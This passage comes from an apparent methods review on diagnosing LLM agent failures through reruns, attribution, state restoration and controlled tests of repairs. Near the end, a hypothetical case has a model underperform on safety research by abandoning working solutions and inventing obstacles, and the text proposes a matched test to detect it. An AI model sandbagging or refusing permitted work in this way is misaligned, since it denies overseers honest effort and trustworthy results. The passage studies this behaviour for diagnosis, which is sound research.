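Suppose the shop agent picks the wrong column in 30 per cent of attempts, and dismisses the summary sheet in 30 per cent of the attempts where it conflicts with the count. The answer is wrong only if both happen. If the agent is rerun from line 3, where it chooses the column, it also gets a new chance to check the sheet later, so it fails in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of reruns. If it is rerun from line 6, the wrong column is already in place and it fails in 30 per cent. The recorded run failed, which counts as a failure rate of 100 per cent, so the rate falls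 by 91 points in the first case and 70 in the second. These reductions add up to 161 points, more than the 100 points by which any change could reduce failures.

The same problem affects steps that had nothing to do with the failure. Rerunning from line 1 would also reduce failures, because the agent gets to choose a column again. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a new decision still clearly reduces failures. In this example, that step is line 6, and the choice of column is ignored.

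To share the credit, Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Start with both decisions free to vary, which gives a failure rate of 9 per cent. Fixing the wrong column raises it to 30 per cent, and fixing the dismissal as well raises it to 100. If the dismissal is fixed first, the column accounts for the second increase. Averaging over the two orders gives

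share of the wrong column = ½ × (0.30 − 0.09) + ½ × (1.00 − 0.30) = 0.455

The dismissal gets the same share, and the two shares add up to all 91 points. In an artificial process with the same probabilities and one irrelevant step, Shah's program estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two relevant steps and about 0 for the irrelevant one.

The calculation requires many reruns because each combination of fixed and free steps has its own failure rate. A run of 66 steps has far too many combinations to test, so the program samples them. Shah tested the method's accuracy only on artificial processes with known causes, and it is hard to say how well it would work on a long run with a limited budget.

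Real runs often contain several errors that could have caused the failure. Naagarajan and Streif note that in TRAIL, a dataset of annotated agent runs, 81 per cent of the traces contain more than one marked error. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) describes a method that first collects possible critical errors and then picks one. In about 40 per cent of the cases it got wrong, the method had collected the error the annotators chose but picked a different one.

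### Failures that no step explains

Sometimes no single step is to blame for a failure. *Before the Fall* compares an agent's chance of failing from some point in a run with its chance of failing from the start. Of 25 natural failures by small models on tasks such as managing calendars and refunds, it classes five as present from the start. Replacing a single step in these runs might still help, but it is more useful to know that the agent couldn't do the task. In 13 others, the agent reached a point from which failure had become more likely. The remaining seven were unstable.

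Omissions are also difficult because many different insertions would repair the run. An agent that never checks a refund policy, for example, could have done so at almost any step. The last step at which a check would still help is useful to know, but it doesn't explain why the agent never checked. A researcher can report the range of steps at which adding the check repairs the run, without choosing one as decisive.

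### Testing claims about an agent's history

People also explain failures by what an agent saw or wrote earlier, as when they say that its own mistakes misled it or that a long conversation confused it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that such a claim needs an executed counterfactual, in which the same agent continues from the same restored state with only the relevant part of its history changed. Reading a finished run can show that an early mistake came before a failure, but not that the agent would have succeeded without it. They describe four kinds of change:

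- Correct the errors in the history. If the agent now succeeds more often, the errors were doing harm.
- Keep the words and change their source, for example by presenting the agent's own claim as a tool's result. This tests whether the agent treats its own statements differently.
- Replace the history with harmless or idealised text of the same length. This helps to separate the effect of the content from that of length.
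- Insert an error, an outdated value or a summary where there was none.

Earlier experiments show that such changes can have large effects. In one that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when its apparent source was changed. In another, models played repeated cooperation games, and replacing the record of 80 rounds with one showing cooperation raised one model's cooperation rate from 6.9 to 97.4 per cent.

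Changing the history alone can create a situation that would never occur. Suppose the shop agent had saved its count of 412 to a file. If a researcher corrects the agent's notes to 389 but leaves the file unchanged, the two conflict. The test then shows the effect of correcting the notes while the file is still wrong. To measure the whole effect of the mistake, the researcher has to rerun the agent from a point before it happened, or correct both the notes and the file.

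The proposed standard doesn't require researchers to rerun every failure. They can instead estimate causes with a method that takes fewer resources, provided they have validated it on failures that others have tested by intervention. The standard doesn't apply to studies that report only how often a pattern occurs, because they make no claim about causes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp haven't yet applied the full standard. They measured the ActBench channels and tested whether restored runs can be trusted, but they have only designed, not run, their experiment comparing kinds of history.

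### Identical snapshots that behave differently

They tested restored runs in a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They saved 24 states partway through a task, restored them, and compared what happened next with the original run. A fixed program chose the actions, so a model's randomness could not affect the result. The restored files matched the saved ones exactly, but the continuation differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20 per cent of the time.

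The cause was the random number generator. A computer normally produces random numbers by moving along a fixed sequence, and the original run had already used part of it. The saved files didn't record the run's position in that sequence, so the restored runs used a different part and different tool calls failed. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored this position as well, all 24 continuations matched the original.

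Comparing restored copies with one another, a common check, would have missed the problem. Five restored copies of each state always agreed because they all started from the same wrong position. Only a comparison with the original run, or with a state rebuilt by repeating all the earlier actions, revealed the difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want studies to report how often an unedited restored run matches its original.

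How much this matters depends on the experiment. The final grade didn't change in any of their tests, partly because the program retried each tool call until it succeeded, and the tests don't show how a language model would react to the different failures. A researcher who compares average success rates doesn't need the same tool call to fail each time, as long as failures are equally likely with and without the edit. But someone who reruns an agent once and sees it succeed could easily attribute the success to the edit when it was due to a tool call that happened not to fail.

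Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found a similar problem in AppWorld, the set of simulated apps. They reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs. With the settings the original researchers declared, 42 runs reproduced the same printed text, database changes and test results. When Liu and Lu reset the random number generator before every interaction, 68 runs did.

Most of the differences were harmless by the end of the run. In 25 cases, the first mismatch was in the printed expiry details of a login token, and in at least 24 of these the final database and test results still matched. Four other runs ended with different database contents, although their printed text and test results were the same. In another case, everything Liu and Lu had checked matched, but the same next command still wrote different data. Whether a state counts as restored therefore depends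 on what the researcher compares and on what the agent will do next. A live agent might also react to a change in the printed text, which a replay of fixed code can't show.

### Runs that nobody can restore

Researchers can do all this because their environments are simulations or copies. An agent working for a real company may have sent an email, paid a supplier or changed a record that other people have since edited, and a website may have changed overnight. Shah excludes real tools with side effects and uses imitation tools that give reproducible results.

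Ordinary logs rarely contain enough information to rerun an agent from a changed step. Ma and colleagues couldn't rerun the published Who&When logs, which contained the agents' messages but not their saved states. They had to run the tasks again with software that saved a checkpoint at every step, and then study the new failures. Rerunning is also harder with a model hosted by another company, because identical requests can produce different text. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a hosted model, none of four comparisons gave the same text, whereas a model they ran themselves reproduced all 34 calls. A researcher using a hosted model therefore has to compare success rates over several continuations.

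If a rerun is impossible, a model can try to predict what a repair would have done. Bonagiri and colleagues do this for steps that their software can't execute. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) never reruns the agent. It starts from a user's complaint, traces the error's possible origins back through the log, proposes repairs and has a language model judge them. On runs from a wireless-network agent, many with several root causes, it found about a third more of the labelled causes than the best alternative. This could be useful for deciding what to investigate, but the score again measures agreement with labels, and nobody has checked whether the proposed repairs would have made the agent succeed.

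## Changing the system on the strength of a diagnosis

A developer who can't restore a failed run can still change the agent's instructions, workflow or training and give it new tasks. Many people who code failures go straight from the most common codes to a list of fixes. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in a post about ITBench, a benchmark that tests agents on running large computer systems, found that incorrect verification was nearly universal and that agents often didn't know when to stop. They advise developers to require outside evidence, such as a cleared alert, before an agent marks a problem as solved, and to let ordinary code decide when a run ends. Each piece of advice is also a prediction that an agent changed in this way will succeed more often and make fewer of the mistakes that prompted the change.

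### Two changes to ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues tested two such repairs on ChatDev, the simulated software company. They had seen its chief product officer agent end discussions with the chief executive agent before covering all the requirements. They first rewrote the agents' instructions to clarify the roles and let only a superior end a conversation.

The main text describes the second change as an added check against the task's overall goal. According to the appendix, it was a loop that sent the work back for revision until the chief technology officer confirmed that the reviewers were satisfied, or until the number of rounds reached a limit.

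They made similar changes to MathChat, in which one agent works on maths problems with another that can run Python. They asked for a written verification in the new instructions and used three agents in the new workflow: a problem solver, a coder and a verifier.

| System and test | Original | New instructions | New workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 programming tasks | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
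| ChatDev, HumanEval (short programming problems) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| MathChat with GPT-4, 200 maths problems | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| MathChat with GPT-4o, 200 maths problems | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |

The paper reports the gains in the first row as "+9.4%" and "+15.6%", but they are percentage points. ChatDev completed 8 of the 32 tasks at first, 11 with the new instructions and 13 with the new workflow. Even if ChatDev still completed every task it had completed before, the evidence is weak. If chance alone decided whether each task switched from failure to success or the reverse, three tasks would all switch in the same direction 25 per cent of the time, and five would do so 6 per cent of the time.

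A language model also labelled the failures before and after the changes. Cemri and colleagues report a decrease across the failure modes, larger for the new workflow, but they show it only in charts. Almost any improvement could cause a general decrease, so it is weak evidence that clearer roles were the reason.

Other results in the paper make that explanation doubtful. When a model labelled ChatDev runs without access to their outcomes, it found no case of an agent disobeying its role. In 100 ChatDev runs that used a Qwen model, it found four. The tasks were not identical and the annotating model may have missed some cases, but such a rare failure probably can't account for three extra successes in 32 tasks. The new instructions also told the tester to look for special cases and not to settle for "generic and superficial cases". Better testing could explain the gain, although in one place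 the paper attributes it to role specifications alone.

The MathChat results are more reliable because the researchers repeated each test six times. The new instructions helped with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, while the three-agent workflow helped with GPT-4o but made no clear difference with GPT-4. The new instructions also included a rule to answer "None" when a problem was missing information. MathChat had previously got stuck on a problem of this kind, with one agent repeatedly telling the other to continue. If the 200 problems included others like it, some of the gain may have come from this rule rather than from verification.

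### Editing a weaker model's reasoning

Another way to find a useful change is to look at what a stronger model does differently. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, developed a method for this called LOT, short for LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy. It works in a loop:

1. A language model reads two models' traces on the same question and describes how they differ.
2. It looks for these features in other traces, and a statistical classifier uses them to predict which model wrote each one.
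3. When a prediction is wrong, the language model proposes more features. The process ends when the list has stayed the same for 20 rounds or the training data reach a set limit.

Code names such as "Omelet" hide the two models' identities from the language model, so it can't draw on information about them from its training data. LOT told apart models that differed widely in size, ancestry or specialism with 80 to 100 per cent accuracy. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the largest Qwen3 model checked more reliably than smaller ones that a method suited the problem. The smaller models often repeated information or switched between theories.

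A feature that distinguishes one model from another doesn't necessarily affect accuracy. On a test of code understanding, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus kept checking the format of its answers but scored about the same as the model it was compared with. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated an odds ratio for each feature to see whether it was more common in right or wrong answers.

They then tried to change the smaller models' reasoning. Each small model summarised its own trace as a list of steps, added or removed steps according to the odds ratios, expanded the edited list into a full trace and answered from that. Just asking the models to reason differently was unlikely to work, because none of the open models they tested could reliably begin its reasoning with a sentence they specified.

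Summarising and expanding a trace could affect accuracy even without the edits, so the models also expanded summaries they had left unchanged. For all four models tested, the edited traces did better than these unedited expansions. For three of the models, the method raised accuracy on GPQA by 3.3 to 5.7 per cent (probably meaning percentage points), averaged over ten runs. Summarising reduced the accuracy of the fourth, Qwen3-1.7B, so much that even its edited traces did worse than the originals.

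This control separates the effect of the edits from the effect of rewriting, but it doesn't show which edit mattered. A model that adds a step to check whether a formula applies has to look at the formula again, and may notice an unrelated mistake. To measure the benefit of a second look, researchers could have the model add the same number of steps, but of a type that was equally common in right and wrong answers.

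### Instructions based on successful traces

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a codebook based on research on human thinking. Its 28 elements include splitting a problem into parts, checking a step and working backwards from the goal. GPT-4.1 marked these elements in 192,212 traces from 18 models. For comparison, the researchers collected 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud on 30 problems, which 15 of the models also solved.

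On those 30 problems, the models' wrong traces contained much less checking than their right ones. The wrong traces were almost as coherent as the right ones, whereas people's reasoning became noticeably less coherent when it went wrong. A reader who relies on coherence would therefore spot a person's mistake more easily than a model's.

In the larger collection, the order of the elements was also associated with success. When models had to diagnose a problem and suggest a solution, they began by reasoning forwards from the given facts in 45 per cent of traces, but the sequence most closely associated with success began with picking out the relevant features. Li and colleagues turned the successful sequence for each type of problem into instructions and put them before the question. For a dilemma, the instructions were to identify the competing positions, think of possible resolutions and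 follow the consequences of each.

They tested the guidance on 15 models and 11 types of problem, with 50 problems of each type per model. Each model had originally got half of its problems right, so the test could also show whether the guidance made models do worse.

| Models | All problems | Ill-structured problems | Dilemmas only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five strongest | +5.3 | +9.7 | +18.8 |
| Middle five | +1.0 | +2.7 | +8.0 |
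| Five weakest | −3.6 | +0.8 | +3.2 |
| All 15 | +0.9 | +4.4 | +10.0 |

The changes are in percentage points. Ill-structured problems, which include dilemmas, have unclear goals or several possible solutions. The paper's summary highlights the gain of 9.7 points, but the average gain over all models and problems was 0.9 points, with a standard error of 0.6. Even the strongest models lost 4 points on logic problems.

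The codes had predicted success better on ill-structured problems than on well-structured ones, and the guidance also helped more on the ill-structured ones. This agreement supports the diagnosis. However, ill-structured problems usually have no answer key, so GPT-4.1 graded responses to them by comparison with an answer from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the guidance. Some of the gain may therefore come from responses becoming more like Claude's without becoming better.

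Researchers could test whether the order of the steps matters by comparing the guidance with equally long instructions based on the sequence that worked for a different type of problem. Human graders could check whether the responses had really improved.

### A repair for the most common failure

A UML class diagram shows the kinds of thing a program deals with, such as customers and orders, and how they are related. Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, studied models that read written requirements, reason about them and then write code for the diagram. They grouped failures by where they arose:

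- The reasoning departs from the requirements. In a design for a film shop, for instance, the model added a supplier that the requirements didn't mention.
- The code departs from the reasoning, as when the model planned an account number and then left it out.
- The reasoning itself is unsound, for example because the model misuses the diagram notation.

In 60 hand-labelled traces from DeepSeek-R1, mismatches between reasoning and code made up 48.2 per cent of failures, departures from the requirements 30.9 per cent and unsound reasoning 20.9 per cent. A developer who prioritised failures by frequency would try to fix the mismatches first.

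The researchers tested two repairs on 13 new cases with three other models. The first was a set of rules to prevent the two less common groups of failure. One rule, for example, required the model to justify each class by quoting a passage from the requirements. The second repair kept these rules and added a review in which the model compared its code with its reasoning. The scores are F1 percentages, which fall when a diagram contains invented elements or lacks required ones.

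| Model | One-line prompt | With rules | With rules and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 78.8 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.5 | 89.9 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.6 | 86.1 | 86.9 |

The rules raised the average score by 4.0 points. The review, which targeted the most common failure, slightly lowered the score for two models and slightly raised it for the third. Rahmanian and colleagues suggest that making code consistent with flawed reasoning doesn't produce a correct diagram.

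The tested models may also have made few such mistakes. When the researchers coded 20 traces from the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mismatches made up only 5.8 per cent of failures. They scored the diagrams in the repair experiment but did not recount the failure types, so it is unclear whether the review had much to correct or whether the rules reduced the failures they targeted.

The one-line prompt is also a weak comparison. It described the model as "a helpful assistant that creates UML class diagrams", while the longer prompt included instructions to list every requirement and reread the text before finishing. These instructions are good for almost any task and might have helped even if the researchers had never coded a trace.

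### Other reasons for an improvement

All these changes did more than correct the suspected fault. ChatDev's loop added further rounds of work, the UML rules made the prompt longer, and an instruction to check an answer can help with many kinds of failure. Training has the same problem, since new training data may teach a model other things as well. Researchers can test these explanations by adding comparisons:

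| Possible reason for the gain | Comparison | Expected result if the diagnosis is right |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt is longer | An equally long but irrelevant instruction | Little or no gain |
| The system does more computation | The original system with the same amount of extra computation | A smaller gain |
| Any sensible instruction helps | A change aimed at a different code | A reduction mainly in that other failure |

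Researchers should also write down before the experiment which failures they expect the change to remove and which they expect to remain, because afterwards they can easily find a reason why it reduced one failure and not another. Coders should then label the new runs without knowing which version of the system produced them.

*Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) proposed some of these precautions for language systems that didn't write reasoning traces. It recommended that researchers define error types precisely, count matching cases across the whole dataset, including correct answers, and test supposed causes by changing the input. Loose definitions led to inconsistent counts. When experts tried to reproduce an error type from the same published description, one found it in 13.8 per cent of all errors and another in 45.2 per cent.

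The Errudite tool lets users define groups of examples and rewrite them automatically. It was tested on a model that answered questions by selecting words from a passage. When asked who created the 2005 theme for the television series *Doctor Who*, the model chose John Debney, who had arranged the 1996 version, instead of Murray Gold. Several experts thought that names or numbers of the right type were distracting the model, and the tool found 192 errors of this kind. However, the model was right 79 per cent of the time when such distractors were present, almost the same as its 80 per cent for all questions with a name, number or similar item as the answer.

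The researchers then replaced the wrong answer in each passage with a meaningless symbol. The model answered 91 of the 192 questions correctly, chose another wrong answer in 56 cases and selected the same place in the passage in 45. This supports the distractor explanation for some of the errors, although distractors rarely misled the model overall. The test probably overstates their effect, because removing the model's original answer makes a different one more likely, whatever caused the mistake. Replacing other words in the passage would show how often the model changes its answer after any edit.

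### From an odd observation to a matched test

A test can also start from something odd that people notice in everyday work. In a hypothetical case, a company's staff notice that a model doing safety research abandons solutions that work and invents obstacles. A coder could label both behaviours but couldn't tell from the labels alone whether the subject of the research caused them, because the safety tasks might simply be harder than other tasks.

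To find out, the staff could give the model the same coding tasks under two descriptions, one presenting them as safety research and the other as research into improving models' capabilities. If the model did clearly worse over many attempts with the safety description, the description must have affected its work.

The test still wouldn't show why the gap exists. Training might have made the model avoid research that it describes as objectionable, or given it less practice with tasks described as safety research. If the first explanation is right, the gap should be larger for research that the model criticises when asked about it directly, whereas lack of practice gives no reason to expect this.

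### Testing one code from start to finish

Suppose the shop's developer suspects that the agent often fails because it explains conflicts away, as it did on line 6. The results in this example are invented.

The developer starts with the codebook's definition of "explains a conflict away unchecked" and adds a rule that the code doesn't apply if the agent runs a check that turns out to be useless. Two people who didn't help write the definition apply it to 50 runs and reach a kappa of 0.74.

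The developer then writes 200 new counting tasks with a second source of figures and runs the agent twice on each. On 50 of the tasks, one attempt succeeds and the other fails. The coders read these 100 runs with the final answers removed. For 18 tasks, the code appears only in the failed attempt, and for 6 only in the successful one. If the code had no link with failure, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2 per cent of the time. Task difficulty cannot explain the split, because each pair of attempts is at the same task.

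The developer now writes down a prediction for each of three instructions. Telling the agent to test any reason for disregarding a conflict should at least halve the failures that carry the code and leave other failures about as common as before. Telling it to reread the task before answering should mainly reduce the other failures, many of which come from forgotten requirements. The third instruction, an equally long placebo about the style of progress notes, should do almost nothing.

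The agent attempts the same 400 new tasks under each condition, and coders label the failures without knowing which instruction it received.

| Added instruction | Failures with the code | Other failures | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 68 | 120 |
| Style of progress notes (placebo) | 49 | 70 | 119 |
| Reread the task | 47 | 56 | 103 |
| Test reasons for disregarding a conflict | 18 | 74 | 92 |

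The results match the prediction. The instruction about conflicts produces 31 fewer failures with the code than the placebo does, but only 27 fewer failures in total. Counting only failures with the code would overstate the benefit, because in some runs the agent now looks into the conflict and still gets the wrong answer, which moves the failure to another column.

The difference of 27 tasks is also unlikely to be due to chance. The agent succeeds on 39 tasks only with the instruction about conflicts and on 12 only with the placebo. If the two instructions were equally good, a split this uneven would happen well under 1 per cent of the time.

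The instruction may have taught the agent to copy the second source's figure instead of investigating. Copying would also have improved its results, because in most of these tasks the second source was right when it disagreed with the agent's count. To test this, the developer writes another 100 tasks in which the second source is out of date. An agent that copied the figure would fail most of them. The developer's agent fails 17 with the instruction about conflicts and 15 with the placebo, so copying can't explain much of the improvement.

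On the 400 tasks, the instruction prevented about 23 per cent of the failures that occurred with the placebo (27 of 119), and most of the benefit came from runs in which the agent would have dismissed a conflict. The experiment doesn't explain why the agent chose the wrong date column. To investigate that, the developer would have to vary the column names or the instructions for choosing between them.
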